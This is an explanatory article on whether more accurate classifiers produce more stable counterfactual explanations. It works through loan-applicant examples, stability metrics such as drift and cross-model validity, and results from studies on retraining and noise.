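# Does higher predictive accuracy mean more stable counterfactual explanations? Evidence from competing classifiers on the same data

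## Counterfactual explanations, accuracy and the meanings of stability

A counterfactual explanation describes how a case would have had to differ for an automated decision to come out the other way. It applies to classifiers, programs that learn from past cases to sort new ones into categories such as "grant the loan" and "refuse the loan". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, brought the idea, which has older roots in philosophy, into the debate over whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation. They wanted explanations to help a person understand a decision, to give grounds for contesting it, and to show what to change to get a different result later, none of which requires describing the inside of the model.

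People who build classifiers usually choose among them by accuracy, the share of new cases they label correctly. Whether the more accurate classifier also gives steadier explanations, ones that hold up when the data change or the model is retrained, is an empirical question. It is hard to answer partly because researchers have used words like "stable" and "robust" for several different things.

### A refused loan

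Take an applicant with an income of $40,000 a year and savings of $4,000. The bank's classifier, Model A, adds her income to twice her savings, both in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who reaches 53. She scores 48, so the bank refuses her. With $5,000 more in income she would have got the loan. With $2,500 more in savings she would have got it too. Both statements are counterfactuals, and the usual convention is to report the closest one, which Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, defines as the solution of

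minimise d(x, x′) over x′, such that f(x′) = c

where x is the applicant as she is, x′ the changed version of her, f the classifier, c the decision she wanted and d a measure of distance. A candidate that meets the condition f(x′) = c is valid. Benchmarks turn this into a rate: *RecourseBench* (2026), for instance, reports validity as the share of inputs for which a method reaches the desired class. That is validity under the model the counterfactual was made for, which says nothing yet about any other model.

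Distance needs more care, because a dollar of income and a dollar of savings are not equally hard to come by. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a person's value and the median. Suppose that gap is $10,000 for income and $4,000 for savings. An extra $5,000 of income adds a distance of 5/10 = 0.5, and an extra $2,500 of savings adds 2.5/4 = 0.625, so the closest counterfactual is an income of $45,000. If the typical gap in savings were $6,000, the closest counterfactual would be the one with extra savings. Yes/no features need another scale because their median absolute deviation is zero, and Russell uses the standard deviation for them. Which counterfactual is closest therefore always depends on how someone chose to weight the features.

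The $45,000 counterfactual scores exactly 53, so it is on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one decision to the other. Closest counterfactuals usually lie on the boundary or just past it, and this causes much of the trouble with them.

### How generators search

The generator, the algorithm that searches for the counterfactual, is separate from the classifier. For linear classifiers such as Model A, Russell writes the search as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A standard solver then finds the exact minimum. The whole-number variables keep categories consistent, so a counterfactual cannot describe someone as both a tenant and a homeowner.

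*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020) presents DiCE, a method that returns several counterfactuals at once. DiCE minimises a single loss that favours counterfactuals that get the desired decision, stay close to the applicant and differ from each other, so she might be told about both her income and her savings. The search starts from random points, so two runs can return different counterfactuals.

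NICE (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) starts from a real case, the most similar person whom the classifier correctly put in the other class. As *counterfactuals* (2023), a paper on a software package of that name, describes it, the method then copies that person's values into the applicant's record one feature at a time until the decision changes. If the applicant's nearest approved neighbour earns $52,000 and has $4,500 saved, copying the income alone is enough, so NICE gives $52,000 as the income she needs. The integer program gave $45,000 for the same model.

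In *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) train a neural network by trial and error, using the classifier's predictions as the reward. The trained network produces counterfactuals in a single pass, without a new search for each person.

Another family of methods restricts the search area. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, contrast the closest counterfactual with the data-supported one, which must lie where the data distribution has positive density. In practice, these methods estimate that region with a generative model. If almost nobody with an income of $45,000 has as little as $4,000 saved, such a method might return an income of $46,000 and savings of $6,000 instead. This counterfactual cannot be closer than the unrestricted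 one, because the search covers fewer candidates, but it often lies well inside the approved region, as it does here with a score of 58.

### What accuracy measures

Baseline accuracy depends on the data. *The Impact of Machine Learning Uncertainty on the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (Christodoulou and Sun, 2026) uses Give Me Some Credit, a loan dataset in which 93% of cases are negative. A program that labels every case negative is 93% accurate on this dataset, but it has no decision boundary, so no counterfactual exists for anybody.

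Suppose a second classifier is given 1,000 cases from the same data, 70 of them positive. It finds 35 of the positives and wrongly flags 35 of the negatives, so it gets 35 + 895 = 930 cases right. Its accuracy is 93%, the same as the first classifier's, even though the first finds no positives. Averaging the share of correct answers within each class shows the difference, giving 50% for the first and about 73% for the second. Christodoulou and Sun describe accuracy as a common proxy for performance when the classes are roughly balanced. Two other datasets they use, German Credit and Adult Income, have minority classes of about 30% and 24%, so always predicting the majority class would be about 70% and 76% accurate. An accuracy of 80% is better than that baseline on both of these datasets but worse than the 93% baseline on the first.

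Even on balanced data, several models with nearly equal accuracy can disagree about individual cases, which is called predictive multiplicity. On data about criminal reoffending, *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) reports a competing model, with error within 1% of the baseline's, that gives 17% of individuals a different prediction. If a different competing model can be chosen for each person, 44% of the predictions are open to conflicting explanations.

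A set of models that perform almost equally well on the same data is called a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) defines it as every model f of a given kind whose expected loss L(f) is at most L(f*) + γ, where f* is the best model and γ is the tolerance. If loss is the error rate, a tolerance of 0.01 includes every model within one percentage point of the best accuracy. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) compares models with a chosen reference model instead, which suits a bank that already has one in use. Under both definitions, the size of the set depends on the tolerance and on which kinds of model are considered.

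### Three measures of stability

Suppose the bank replaces Model A with either Model B, which gives savings more weight, or Model C, which only raises the approval threshold slightly. The applicant's income and savings do not change, and both models still refuse her. All amounts below are in thousands of dollars, and distances use the same weights as before.

| Model | Approves when | Her closest counterfactual | Distance from Model A's counterfactual | Accepts Model A's counterfactual? |
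|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | income + 2 × savings ≥ 53 | income 45, savings 4 | 0 | yes |
| B | income + 3 × savings ≥ 55 | income 40, savings 5 | 0.75 | yes |
| C | income + 2 × savings ≥ 53.5 | income 45.5, savings 4 | 0.05 | no |

Drift is how far the counterfactual for the same person moves when the data or the model changes. Under Model B it moves a long way: the advice was to earn more, and now it is to save $1,000 more. Christodoulou and Sun measure drift with a normalised distance,

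D = Σ wⱼ|aⱼ − bⱼ| / Σ wⱼ|bⱼ|

where b is the original counterfactual, a the new one and wⱼ the weight of feature j. For Model B this gives 0.75/5.5, or about 0.14. That looks small, but the denominator is the size of the counterfactual itself and not the size of the change it recommends. The original recommendation was a move of 0.5, so the advice has shifted by more than its own length.

Cross-model validity is the share of counterfactuals made for one model that a second model also accepts, and the invalidation rate is the share it rejects. Model B accepts the old counterfactual of anyone with at least $2,000 in savings, so if 150 of 200 refused applicants have that much, cross-model validity is 75%. Every closest counterfactual for Model A scores exactly 53, so Model C rejects all of them, and cross-model validity is zero even though nobody's counterfactual has moved by more than $500.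 For our applicant, switching to Model B causes large drift but leaves the old counterfactual valid, while switching to Model C causes little drift but makes it invalid.

Input sensitivity measures how much a counterfactual changes when the model stays fixed and the person changes slightly. Under Model A, an otherwise identical applicant earning $39,500 would get the same counterfactual, an income of $45,000. Suppose instead that a Model D approves anyone with an income of at least $45,000 or savings of at least $6,100. The original applicant's closest counterfactual is still the higher income, at a distance of 0.5 against 0.525 for savings. For the neighbour earning $39,500, the distances are 0.55 for income and 0.525 for savings, so the generator recommends savings. The two people are 0.05 apart, but their counterfactuals are 1.075 apart, more than twenty times as far. *Issues with post-hoc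 counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) discusses a metric of this sort, the largest such ratio among a case's near neighbours. If the bank retrains Model D and gets exactly the same rule, drift is zero and cross-model validity is 100%, but the ratio is just as high as before.

The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) draws similar distinctions. It treats model changes and multiplicity among models as problems of validity, and input changes as a problem because similar people may get dissimilar counterfactuals. It adds a fourth concern, noisy execution. For example, the applicant might follow the advice but reach $44,900 instead of $45,000, and Model A would refuse her again.

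The flip rate, the share of inputs for which a search of fixed size finds any counterfactual, differs from all of these. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare image and text classifiers. The search moves step by step towards the most likely alternative class, stays within a fixed radius, and stops when the label changes or the steps run out. With a radius of 0.4, our applicant has a counterfactual within reach under Model B, at 0.25, but not under A or C, where the closest are at 0.5 and 0.55. The flip rate describes how close the boundary lies to people, so Models A and C look alike by that measure even though C rejects every closest counterfactual made for A. Gemou and colleagues intend the search as a probe, not an optimal solver, so a failure to flip does not prove that there was no counterfactual within the radius.

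### Why stability matters, and why it is not enough

Wachter and colleagues tied their third aim to the current model, and Mothilal and colleagues likewise assume an algorithm that stays much the same. But banks retrain their models. Suppose the applicant does what the bank told her and spends two years raising her income to $45,000. If Model C is in use when she reapplies, she will be refused again. Drift causes a different kind of harm, because an explanation that moves from income to savings between two versions of a model gives her poor grounds for contesting either decision. It is less clear how much this affects real applicants, since Jiang and colleagues found no user experiments on it in the studies they surveyed.

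Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, prove that a counterfactual without a certain kind of stability carries no information about the classifier's behaviour elsewhere. They compare all the continuous scoring functions that agree with the classifier's score for the applicant with the smaller set that also fits the explanation. The explanation is informative if the smaller set is less able to match random labels on randomly drawn cases. A bare counterfactual fixes the decision at only one point. Because a continuous function can take any values at finitely many points, every function in the larger set has a counterpart in the smaller set that behaves identically on the drawn cases, so the explanation is uninformative. If the explanation instead gives a whole region in which the classifier must approve, drawn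 cases can land inside it, and some labels become impossible to match.

"Stable" has two meanings in this theorem, and either is sufficient. The first is that the decision stays favourable throughout some box around the counterfactual, which is close to what Jiang and colleagues call robustness to noisy execution. The second is that the classifier refuses everyone in some box around the applicant, and the same change would get each of them approved. Advice to earn exactly $45,000 fails both tests under Model A, because anyone a dollar short is refused. Advice to earn $46,000 passes, and the bank could add that it holds as long as her income stays above $45,500 and her savings above $3,750. Günther and colleagues want lenders to supply such statements on an "explanation card", along with the size of the region, since a box a few cents wide would satisfy the theorem without being useful to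 applicants.

This differs from both drift and cross-model validity. The $46,000 counterfactual scores 54, so a new model with a bar of 55 would reject it. The second sense also differs slightly from input sensitivity. Under Model D, a $6,000 raise works for everyone with an income between $39,000 and $45,000 and savings below $6,100, so that advice is stable around the input. But a generator that reports the closest counterfactuals still recommends different changes to similar applicants. According to the sample cards, similar applicants "are advised of the same changes". This claim is slightly stronger than the definition, which guarantees only that the same change would work for them.

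An explainer can also easily be stable without explaining anything useful. Laugel and colleagues point out that an explainer that gives everyone the same answer, however wrong, achieves perfect stability on the metric for input sensitivity. A correct answer can have the same flaw. For example, a bank could tell every refused applicant that an income of $1 million would have secured the loan. That counterfactual is valid for all of models A to D, does not drift, and is identical for neighbours. Only its distance shows the problem, at 96 for our applicant compared with 0.5 for the closest counterfactual.

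Laugel and colleagues' second point is harder to address. When neighbours get different counterfactuals, the generator may be at fault, or the decision boundary may really run that way, as it does in Model D. Drift raises the same problem. Once Model B is in use, saving another $1,000 is the smallest change that would get the applicant her loan. A generator that kept recommending $5,000 more in income would score perfectly on drift, even though that is twice as much as she needs to do.

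## Why equally accurate classifiers can explain the same decision differently

Accurate classifiers have to agree about most people, which is the best reason to expect their explanations of decisions to be similar. When two yes/no classifiers give the same person different answers, exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree is at most the sum of their error rates. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on at most 20% of cases, and two that are each 99% accurate can disagree on at most 2%.

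*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* gives 2R + ε as the upper bound on the share of cases where a competing model disagrees with a baseline model. R is the baseline's error rate, and ε is the extra error the competing model may have. The paper's example that reaches this bound has 100 cases in four equal groups at the corners of a square, with the positive groups at opposite corners. A straight line can get at most three corners right, so the best linear classifiers are 75% accurate. There are four of them, each wrong about a different corner, so any two disagree on 50 cases.

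Two classifiers usually disagree on a smaller share of cases than the sum of their error rates, because they tend to misclassify the same cases. The share on which they disagree is e₁ + e₂ − 2b, where e₁ and e₂ are the error rates and b is the share of cases that both get wrong. Two 90% accurate classifiers that have half their errors in common disagree on 10% of cases.

For models that predict a number, Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, measure disagreement as D, the average squared difference between two models' predictions. If both models are nearly perfect, D must be nearly zero, but as they note, few real problems allow near-perfect prediction. They get further with an identity:

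D(f₁, f₂) = 2 (MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2 MSE(f̄))

where MSE is mean squared error and f̄ is the average of the two models. Suppose the outcome is 1 and the models predict 0.7 and 0.5. Their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.25, the average prediction of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.16, and the formula gives 0.04, which is indeed the square of 0.2. So two models can differ only as far as averaging them would reduce the error. If even a somewhat larger model would do little better, averaging cannot help much, and the two must nearly agree. Eaton and colleagues use this to prove that independently trained models come to agree under several common training methods.

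This makes agreement easier to get, but it also makes agreement less closely related to accuracy. The condition is that a larger model would not do much better, and two models with poor accuracy can both meet it.

Both results also measure disagreement on cases drawn from the same population as the data, but a generator constructs counterfactuals and places the closest ones at the decision boundary. Suppose two 99% accurate classifiers disagree on 2% of cases, and a strip along the boundary contains 2% of cases. If all the disagreement and all the counterfactuals fall inside that strip, the second classifier might reject every counterfactual built for the first. In any part of the strip that contains no cases, the classifiers can disagree everywhere without affecting their accuracy.

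### Three rules that are never wrong

Suppose x₁ is an applicant's income and x₂ her savings, both measured from the average. The data contain refused applicants at (−1, −1) and (−2, −2) and accepted ones at (1, 1) and (2, 2). Rule f uses only income, g only savings, and h their sum. All three classify every case correctly. The table shows each rule's counterfactual explanation for the applicant at (−1, −1), using straight-line distance.

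| Rule | Accepts when | Her closest counterfactual lies just past | Distance | Other rules that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | x₁ > 0 | (0, −1) | 1 | none |
| g | x₂ > 0 | (−1, 0) | 1 | none |
| h | x₁ + x₂ > 0 | (0, 0) | 1.41 | f and g |

Rule g rejects f's counterfactual, (0.01, −1), because savings are still below zero, and h rejects it because the sum is −0.99. Likewise, f and h reject g's counterfactual. A counterfactual for h, such as (0.01, 0.01), passes under all three rules. If the bank replaces f with g, the drift is 1.41, which is more than the applicant's distance from the counterfactual for either f or g.

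The rules f and g classify everyone in the data the same way, so the disagreement bound holds with zero on both sides. In this dataset, people with higher incomes always have higher savings too, so we cannot tell from the data which of the two matters. The counterfactuals of f and g describe people with higher income but not higher savings, or the reverse, and there are no such people in the data.

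The counterfactual from h succeeds partly because of which rival classifiers were chosen. A rule that accepts when x₁ + x₂ is above 0.5 also classifies all four cases correctly, but it refuses (0.01, 0.01). Still, a bank using f could recommend h's counterfactual instead of f's. The applicant would have to move 41% further, but the advice would still work if the bank switched to g or h.

Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, measured how often such common advice exists on real data. One experiment tested 24 linear models of similar accuracy on German Credit, using applicants whom at least half the models refused and allowing a maximum change of 2 in standardised units. On average across the models, 92.5% of applicants could satisfy a single model within that limit. Only 64.4% could satisfy all 24 models when allowed a different change for each, and 57.2%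 could do so with one change. Conflicts like the one between f and g therefore accounted for 7.2 percentage points of the drop from 92.5% to 57.2%. Most of the drop came from applicants who were too far from at least one model's boundary, and with a maximum change of 5, Jabbari's method found common advice for 99.7% of applicants.

A counterfactual that several classifiers accept can still fail on others. In another of Jabbari's experiments, a solver searched for the closest point that 12 neural networks all accepted. Jabbari then tested these points on 50 more networks with different random starting weights and feature subsets. Across six datasets and two budgets each, at most 2% of the points passed the demanding test of satisfying all 50 networks. A method that used the whole budget to raise the lowest score among the 12 networks did much better on some datasets. It reached 90% on criminal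 reoffending data with a budget of 3, but only 20% on German Credit.

### Where retrained models differ

Earlier work on retraining often assumed that a model's parameters move only a limited distance. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, point out that parameters can change drastically while predictions on real cases hardly change. They replace this assumption with "naturally-occurring model change". Let m(x) be the old model's score at x, between 0 and 1, and let M(x) be the retrained model's score, which is random because training is. The new assumption requires that M(x) equal m(x) on average over possible retrainings, and that the variance of M(x) be at most a small constant ν wherever real data lie. It also limits how steeply scores can change from point to point.

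The average gap between old and new scores on real cases is therefore at most √ν in expectation, or 0.02 if ν is 0.0004. Away from the data, the definition sets no such limit on the variance. Hamman and colleagues illustrate this on a synthetic dataset, where networks retrained from different starting weights had similar boundaries in dense regions but quite different ones in sparse regions. They also prove that no counterfactual stays valid under every similar model, since someone could take the old model and reverse its decision at that point alone.

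Hamman and colleagues ran experiments on five datasets, and their main results cover two on credit and one of fetal heart recordings. For each dataset, they trained a neural network, found the closest counterfactuals, and retrained the network 50 times with new starting weights. The closest counterfactuals by straight-line distance had a cross-model validity of 13.5% on HELOC (applications for home-equity credit), 26.6% on German Credit and 19.7% on the heart recordings. They describe the accuracy of this type of network only as satisfactory, so these figures do not come from models matched on accuracy.

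These failures seem to depend more on how far the counterfactuals lie past the boundary than on whether there is data near them. Hamman and colleagues warn that closest counterfactuals often fall far from the data, but their outlier test, though coarse, classed essentially all of those on the heart recordings as ordinary, and four in five still failed. On HELOC, about seven in eight passed the outlier test. When Hamman and colleagues pushed those counterfactuals further past the boundary, raising the average distance from 0.11 to 0.29, validity rose to 98.5%, although slightly fewer passed as ordinary. Choosing the nearest real case on the approved side gave a validity of only 51.1%, at a distance of 0.56.

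The low figures are also hard to reconcile with the first condition in the definition. If retrained scores scatter evenly around the old score, a counterfactual exactly on the threshold should pass about half the time, not 13.5%. One plausible explanation is selection. The generator looks for the nearest point that the old model accepts, so it tends to find points that this model scores unusually high, and the retrained models don't score those points as high. Hamman and colleagues observe a similar effect in their synthetic example, where the original model had overfitted to certain points.

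Xu and Wu (2024), in *Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, also find the first condition too strict and hard to verify. They require only that the typical difference between old and new scores across the data is at most some δ. Their guarantee limits how far the new score at a counterfactual can fall below the old model's average score nearby. The permitted fall includes the term δκ, where κ compares the points sampled around the counterfactual with the density of real data there. If the sampled points are the real cases in a neighbourhood that contains a share p of the data, κ equals 1/√p. With δ = 0.02, a neighbourhood containing 1% of the data gives a term of 0.2. One containing 0.01% gives a term of 2, which guarantees nothing because scores run from 0 to 1. A model change that is small on average can therefore still be large where there are few real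 cases.

### A hundred retrainings at the same accuracy

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained five types of model 100 times each and compared the risks the models predicted for the same 10,000 people. They simulated the people and the training data, so they knew each person's true risk. When they drew 5,000 new training cases for each run, every type averaged 74.0 to 74.1% accuracy, from a logistic regression with 6 parameters to a neural network with 33,841.

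The table gives their results at that sample size for people with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, just below the decision threshold of about 0.53. "Spread" is the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of a person's predicted risks.

| Model | Spread, new training data | Pairs of retrained models that disagree on the decision | Spread, same data and new random seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.081 | 10.4% | 0 |
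| Logistic regression, trained in random order | 0.114 | 13.0% | 0.105 |
| Logistic regression with polynomial terms | 0.130 | 16.8% | 0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.128 | 14.0% | 0.069 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 0.154 | 15.5% | 0.093 |

Two-layer networks with the same overall accuracy could give the same person risk estimates 15 percentage points apart, compared with 8 points for plain logistic regression. Decisions changed only near the threshold. Practically no pair of models produced different decisions for people with a true risk below 0.3 or above 0.7.

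More flexible models were less stable when the training data changed, but the last column shows a different pattern. Plain logistic regression has a single best solution, which its training method finds every time. When Miller and Blume trained it with stochastic gradient descent, which processes the cases in random order, it was at least as sensitive to the seed as the networks were. The training procedure can therefore matter as much as flexibility. Miller and Blume describe the seed's effect on neural networks as comparable to that of new data. This is roughly true at 5,000 cases, but at 500 the two-layer network's spread was 0.137 from the seed and 0.491 from new data.

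When the exercise was repeated on deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, the networks were again less stable than logistic regression. But their predicted risks varied most among high-risk patients, whose risks were far above the treatment threshold of about 7%, so much of the variation did not change any decision.

Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, found similar differences among 6,087 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis. Two forms of logistic regression and a neural network all had an AUC of 0.84, so each had an 84% chance of ranking a random patient with a clot above one without. One patient's estimated risk was 2.8% under one logistic regression and 1.1% under the other, on either side of the 2% threshold. However, models with the same AUC can differ in accuracy. At the 2% threshold, the published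 sensitivity and specificity imply an accuracy of about 44% for standard logistic regression and 76% for the neural network. The study is therefore weaker evidence than the simulation about equally accurate models.

Neither study generated any counterfactuals, so the step from unstable predictions to unstable explanations is an inference, though a fairly short one for cross-model validity. A closest counterfactual scores right at the threshold, where Miller and Blume found that decisions change most. If retrained scores scatter evenly around the old one, about half the new models will reject it, however small the spread is. The spread determines how far above the threshold a counterfactual must score for most retrained models to accept it. By the simulation's figures, it would need to score 0.04 above the threshold under plain logistic regression, and almost 0.08 above with the two-layer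 network, for about 97.5% of retrained models to accept it. These margins are in predicted risk. How much more an applicant would have to earn or save depends on how steeply the score rises with income or savings. Selection by the generator would make the required margin larger.

Drift is harder to infer because a small change in scores moves the counterfactual a long way where the score is nearly flat, or where two different changes to the input are almost equally small.

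### What more data can settle

More data reduces variation from sampling. In Miller and Blume's simulation, going from 500 to 5,000 cases cut the spread near the threshold from 0.260 to 0.081 for plain logistic regression and from 0.491 to 0.154 for the two-layer network. Both fell by a factor of about 3.2, roughly the square root of the tenfold increase in data, so halving the spread would take about four times as many cases. The extra data did less to reduce variation from the random seed. With the training data fixed, the two-layer network's spread fell only from 0.137 to 0.093, and the spread for logistic regression trained in random order rose from 0.083 to 0.105.

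Data can also settle disagreements about groups of people. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, prove that if two models disagree substantially, at least one of them can be improved. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes the procedure, which finds a group on which the models disagree, compares their predictions with the group's actual outcomes, and corrects a model that was wrong on average. Suppose one model gives 1,000 applicants an average default risk of 30%, the other gives them 50%, and 31% of them default. The second model is clearly wrong about this group, and correcting it makes it more accurate. Repeating the procedure produces two models that make almost the same predictions for almost everyone.

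"Everywhere" here means only where there are people. Rules f, g and h already agree on every applicant in the data, so the procedure has nothing to correct.

Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, give a formula that shows why more of the same data would not help. For linear models fitted by squared error with a penalty λ on large weights, the Rashomon set is exactly an ellipsoid. The range of scores that its members give to a point x is proportional to

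√(xᵀH⁻¹x), with H = XᵀX + λI

where X is the table of training cases and I is the identity matrix. H is large in directions in which the data vary a lot, and there the models must nearly agree. In the three-rule example all the data lie on the diagonal. With λ = 1, H is 21 along the diagonal and 1 across it, so the models' scores at f's counterfactual, (0, −1), range 3.3 times as widely as at a point equally far from the centre along the diagonal. Ten times as many applicants on the diagonal, with the same tolerance and penalty, would narrow the range along the diagonal by two thirds. At (0, −1) it would narrow by 2%.

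A single applicant off the diagonal would help far more in telling the classifiers apart. For example, f and h accept an applicant at (2, −1), who has a high income and low savings, but g refuses. If that applicant should be accepted, g is wrong. An applicant at (−1, 2) who should also be accepted would rule out f.

That would leave both h and the rule that accepts when x₁ + x₂ is above 0.5. This rule classifies both new applicants correctly but still refuses h's counterfactual. More cases close to the boundary would narrow the range of possible thresholds, but as long as any range remains, a counterfactual that only just passes under one threshold will fail under a slightly higher one.

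## Four classifiers compared as their data get noisier

Miller and Blume measured unstable predictions, so the stability of explanations can only be inferred from their results. Christodoulou and Sun generated counterfactual explanations for four types of classifier trained on the same data. They added noise to the data in steps so that accuracy fell, and recorded how far each person's counterfactual moved.

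Their results bear on two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a classifier's counterfactuals drift further as noise lowers its accuracy. The second is that the more accurate of two classifiers drifts less. A bank choosing a model needs the second claim, which does not follow from the first. Suppose noise takes a random forest from 90% to 80% accuracy while its drift rises from 1 to 4, and takes a neural network from 88% to 76% while its drift rises from 1 to 3. Both classifiers drift more as they lose accuracy, but on the noisy data the random forest drifts more than the neural network despite being more accurate.

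### The experiment

The four classifiers are logistic regression, a Bayesian version that keeps a range of plausible weights instead of one best estimate, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and a neural network. The four counterfactual generators are Russell's integer program, DiCE, NICE and the reinforcement-learning method of Samoilescu and colleagues. The integer program handles only the two logistic regressions, and only NICE and DiCE appear with all three of ordinary logistic regression, the forest and the network. Comparing logistic regression under the integer program with a forest under NICE therefore changes both the classifier and the generator.

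Christodoulou and Sun made four synthetic datasets, the simplest with two features, and two altered versions of dataset 3. They also used three real datasets. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. Adult Income is US census data, used to predict whether a person's income is above or below $50,000, and they took a 20% sample of about 10,000 people. From Give Me Some Credit, they took a tenth of the training portion. The test sets have 990 cases in each of the first three synthetic datasets, 1,650 in dataset 4 and about 3,000 in each of the two larger real datasets.

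Christodoulou and Sun added random amounts to the features and randomly flipped some labels, choosing the noise levels so that accuracy would fall roughly in a straight line. On dataset 1, accuracy fell from 99% on the original data to 68% halfway up the noise scale and 58% at the top. The scale had up to ten steps on the synthetic data and on Give Me Some Credit, eight on Adult Income and five on German Credit. At each step they retrained every classifier, ran the generators again, and compared each new counterfactual with the one from the same pairing of classifier and generator at the lowest noise level.

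Each pairing is therefore compared only with itself. Rules f and g from the three-rule example, which give the same applicant contradictory advice, would both have zero drift here if retraining returned the same rule each time. The experiment measures how stable a classifier's explanations are as noise increases, not whether two classifiers explain a decision in the same way.

### What the distance counts

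Drift is the same normalised distance used to compare Models A and B. It is the weighted difference between the new counterfactual and the one at the lowest noise level, divided by the weighted size of the latter. The weights for numerical features again come from the median absolute deviation, while a categorical feature has a weight of 1/(0.674σ), where σ is its standard deviation. The factor of 0.674 makes the two kinds of weight comparable, because the median absolute deviation of a normal distribution is 0.674 standard deviations.

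Suppose the two features are income, with a typical gap of $10,000, and home ownership, coded 1 for owners and 0 for tenants. If half the applicants own their homes, σ for home ownership is 0.5 and its weight is about 2.97. Suppose also that the low-noise counterfactual is a tenant earning $45,000 and the noisier model's counterfactual is an owner earning $47,000. The numerator is 0.2 + 2.97 = 3.17 and the denominator is 4.5 + 0 = 4.5, so the drift is 0.70, nearly all of it from the change in home ownership.

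The denominator is a distance from zero, and the position of zero depends on the software. Before training, programs often subtract the average from each number. If the average income is $44,000, the low-noise counterfactual then has an income of 1 instead of 45, its size is 0.1, and the same change in advice gives a drift of about 32. The generators in the experiment take in the data at different stages of processing. The integer program needs the fully processed version, whereas NICE and DiCE can take an earlier version along with the functions that process it. Unless Christodoulou and Sun put all the counterfactuals on one scale before measuring drift, a higher figure for one generator doesn't necessarily mean that its advice changed more.

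### Drift as one classifier loses accuracy

NICE allows the clearest comparison because it ran on three classifiers. The table shows the median drift at low, medium and high noise, in that order. A dash means Christodoulou and Sun report no figure.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic 1 | 0.00, 0.33, 0.31 | 0.00, 0.43, 0.63 | 0.20, 0.36, 0.55 |
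| Synthetic 3 | 0.51, 1.03, 1.15 | 0.48, 0.95, 1.09 | 0.60, 1.08, 1.23 |
| Synthetic 4 | 0.33, 0.98, 1.23 | 0.39, 1.01, 1.23 | 0.38, 0.99, 1.22 |
| German Credit | 0.50, 1.01, – | 0.51, 0.93, – | 0.56, 1.04, – |
| Adult Income | 0.59, 1.32, 1.62 | 0.66, 1.36, 1.57 | 0.69, 1.50, 1.68 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 6.33, –, – | 5.39, 9.49, 10.54 | 5.69, 9.20, 8.28 |

Synthetic dataset 2 is omitted because its printed table is identical to the one for dataset 1. This looks like a copying mistake, since the significance tests for the two datasets differ and the repeated figures fit only the tests for dataset 1.

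Drift rises from low to medium noise in all 17 cases with figures for both levels, and from medium to high noise in 12 of 14. With DiCE, it rises at every step for which there are figures. Christodoulou and Sun report that a 25% fall in accuracy doubled drift on dataset 3 and tripled it on dataset 4. Drift levelled off once accuracy fell to around 0.7.

They take the levelling off as a sign that the counterfactuals stabilise. Drift could also stop rising because the new counterfactuals may by then have lost most of their connection with the old ones. If every feature follows a bell curve centred on zero, two unrelated points are on average about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from zero. On datasets 3 and 4, almost all the high-noise medians lie between 1.09 and 1.31.

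Drift generally rose with noise, but there were exceptions. On dataset 1, logistic regression with the integer program had a median drift of 0.00 at low noise, 0.30 at medium and 0.18 at high. The classifier was less accurate at high noise than at medium, yet its drift was smaller. Christodoulou and Sun attribute the general rise to noise making the decision boundary more complicated. That is plausible for a forest or a network, but the boundary of a logistic regression on two features is always a straight line, however noisy the data are.

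Accuracy can fall without any drift in the counterfactuals. Suppose a bank classifies applicants by a single score, and the scores of good and bad borrowers follow bell curves centred on +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold is zero, which classifies about 84% of applicants correctly. If noise raises the standard deviation to 2, accuracy falls to about 69%, but the best threshold is still zero, so every closest counterfactual stays where it was. With symmetrical noise like this, drift comes only from the extra error in estimating the threshold, which depends on how many cases there are and how flexible the model is.

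On two of the real datasets, the integer program's median drift fell as noise increased, even though accuracy fell too. On German Credit it dropped from 20.98 at low noise to 7.10 at medium, and on Adult Income it went from 7.68 to 5.67 to 4.80. On Give Me Some Credit, drift rose with noise as usual, from 4.72 to 8.98 to 9.52. A drift of 20.98 is also odd in itself. By the triangle inequality, the new counterfactual must be at least about 20 times as large as the old one, measured from zero. This could be real instability. In a linear model, the closest counterfactual often puts the whole change into one feature, as it did for the applicant who could raise either her income or her savings, and a slight change in the weights can switch it to another. But the drift could also be this large because many of the baseline counterfactuals lay near zero on the processed scale, as in the example with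 a drift of 32.

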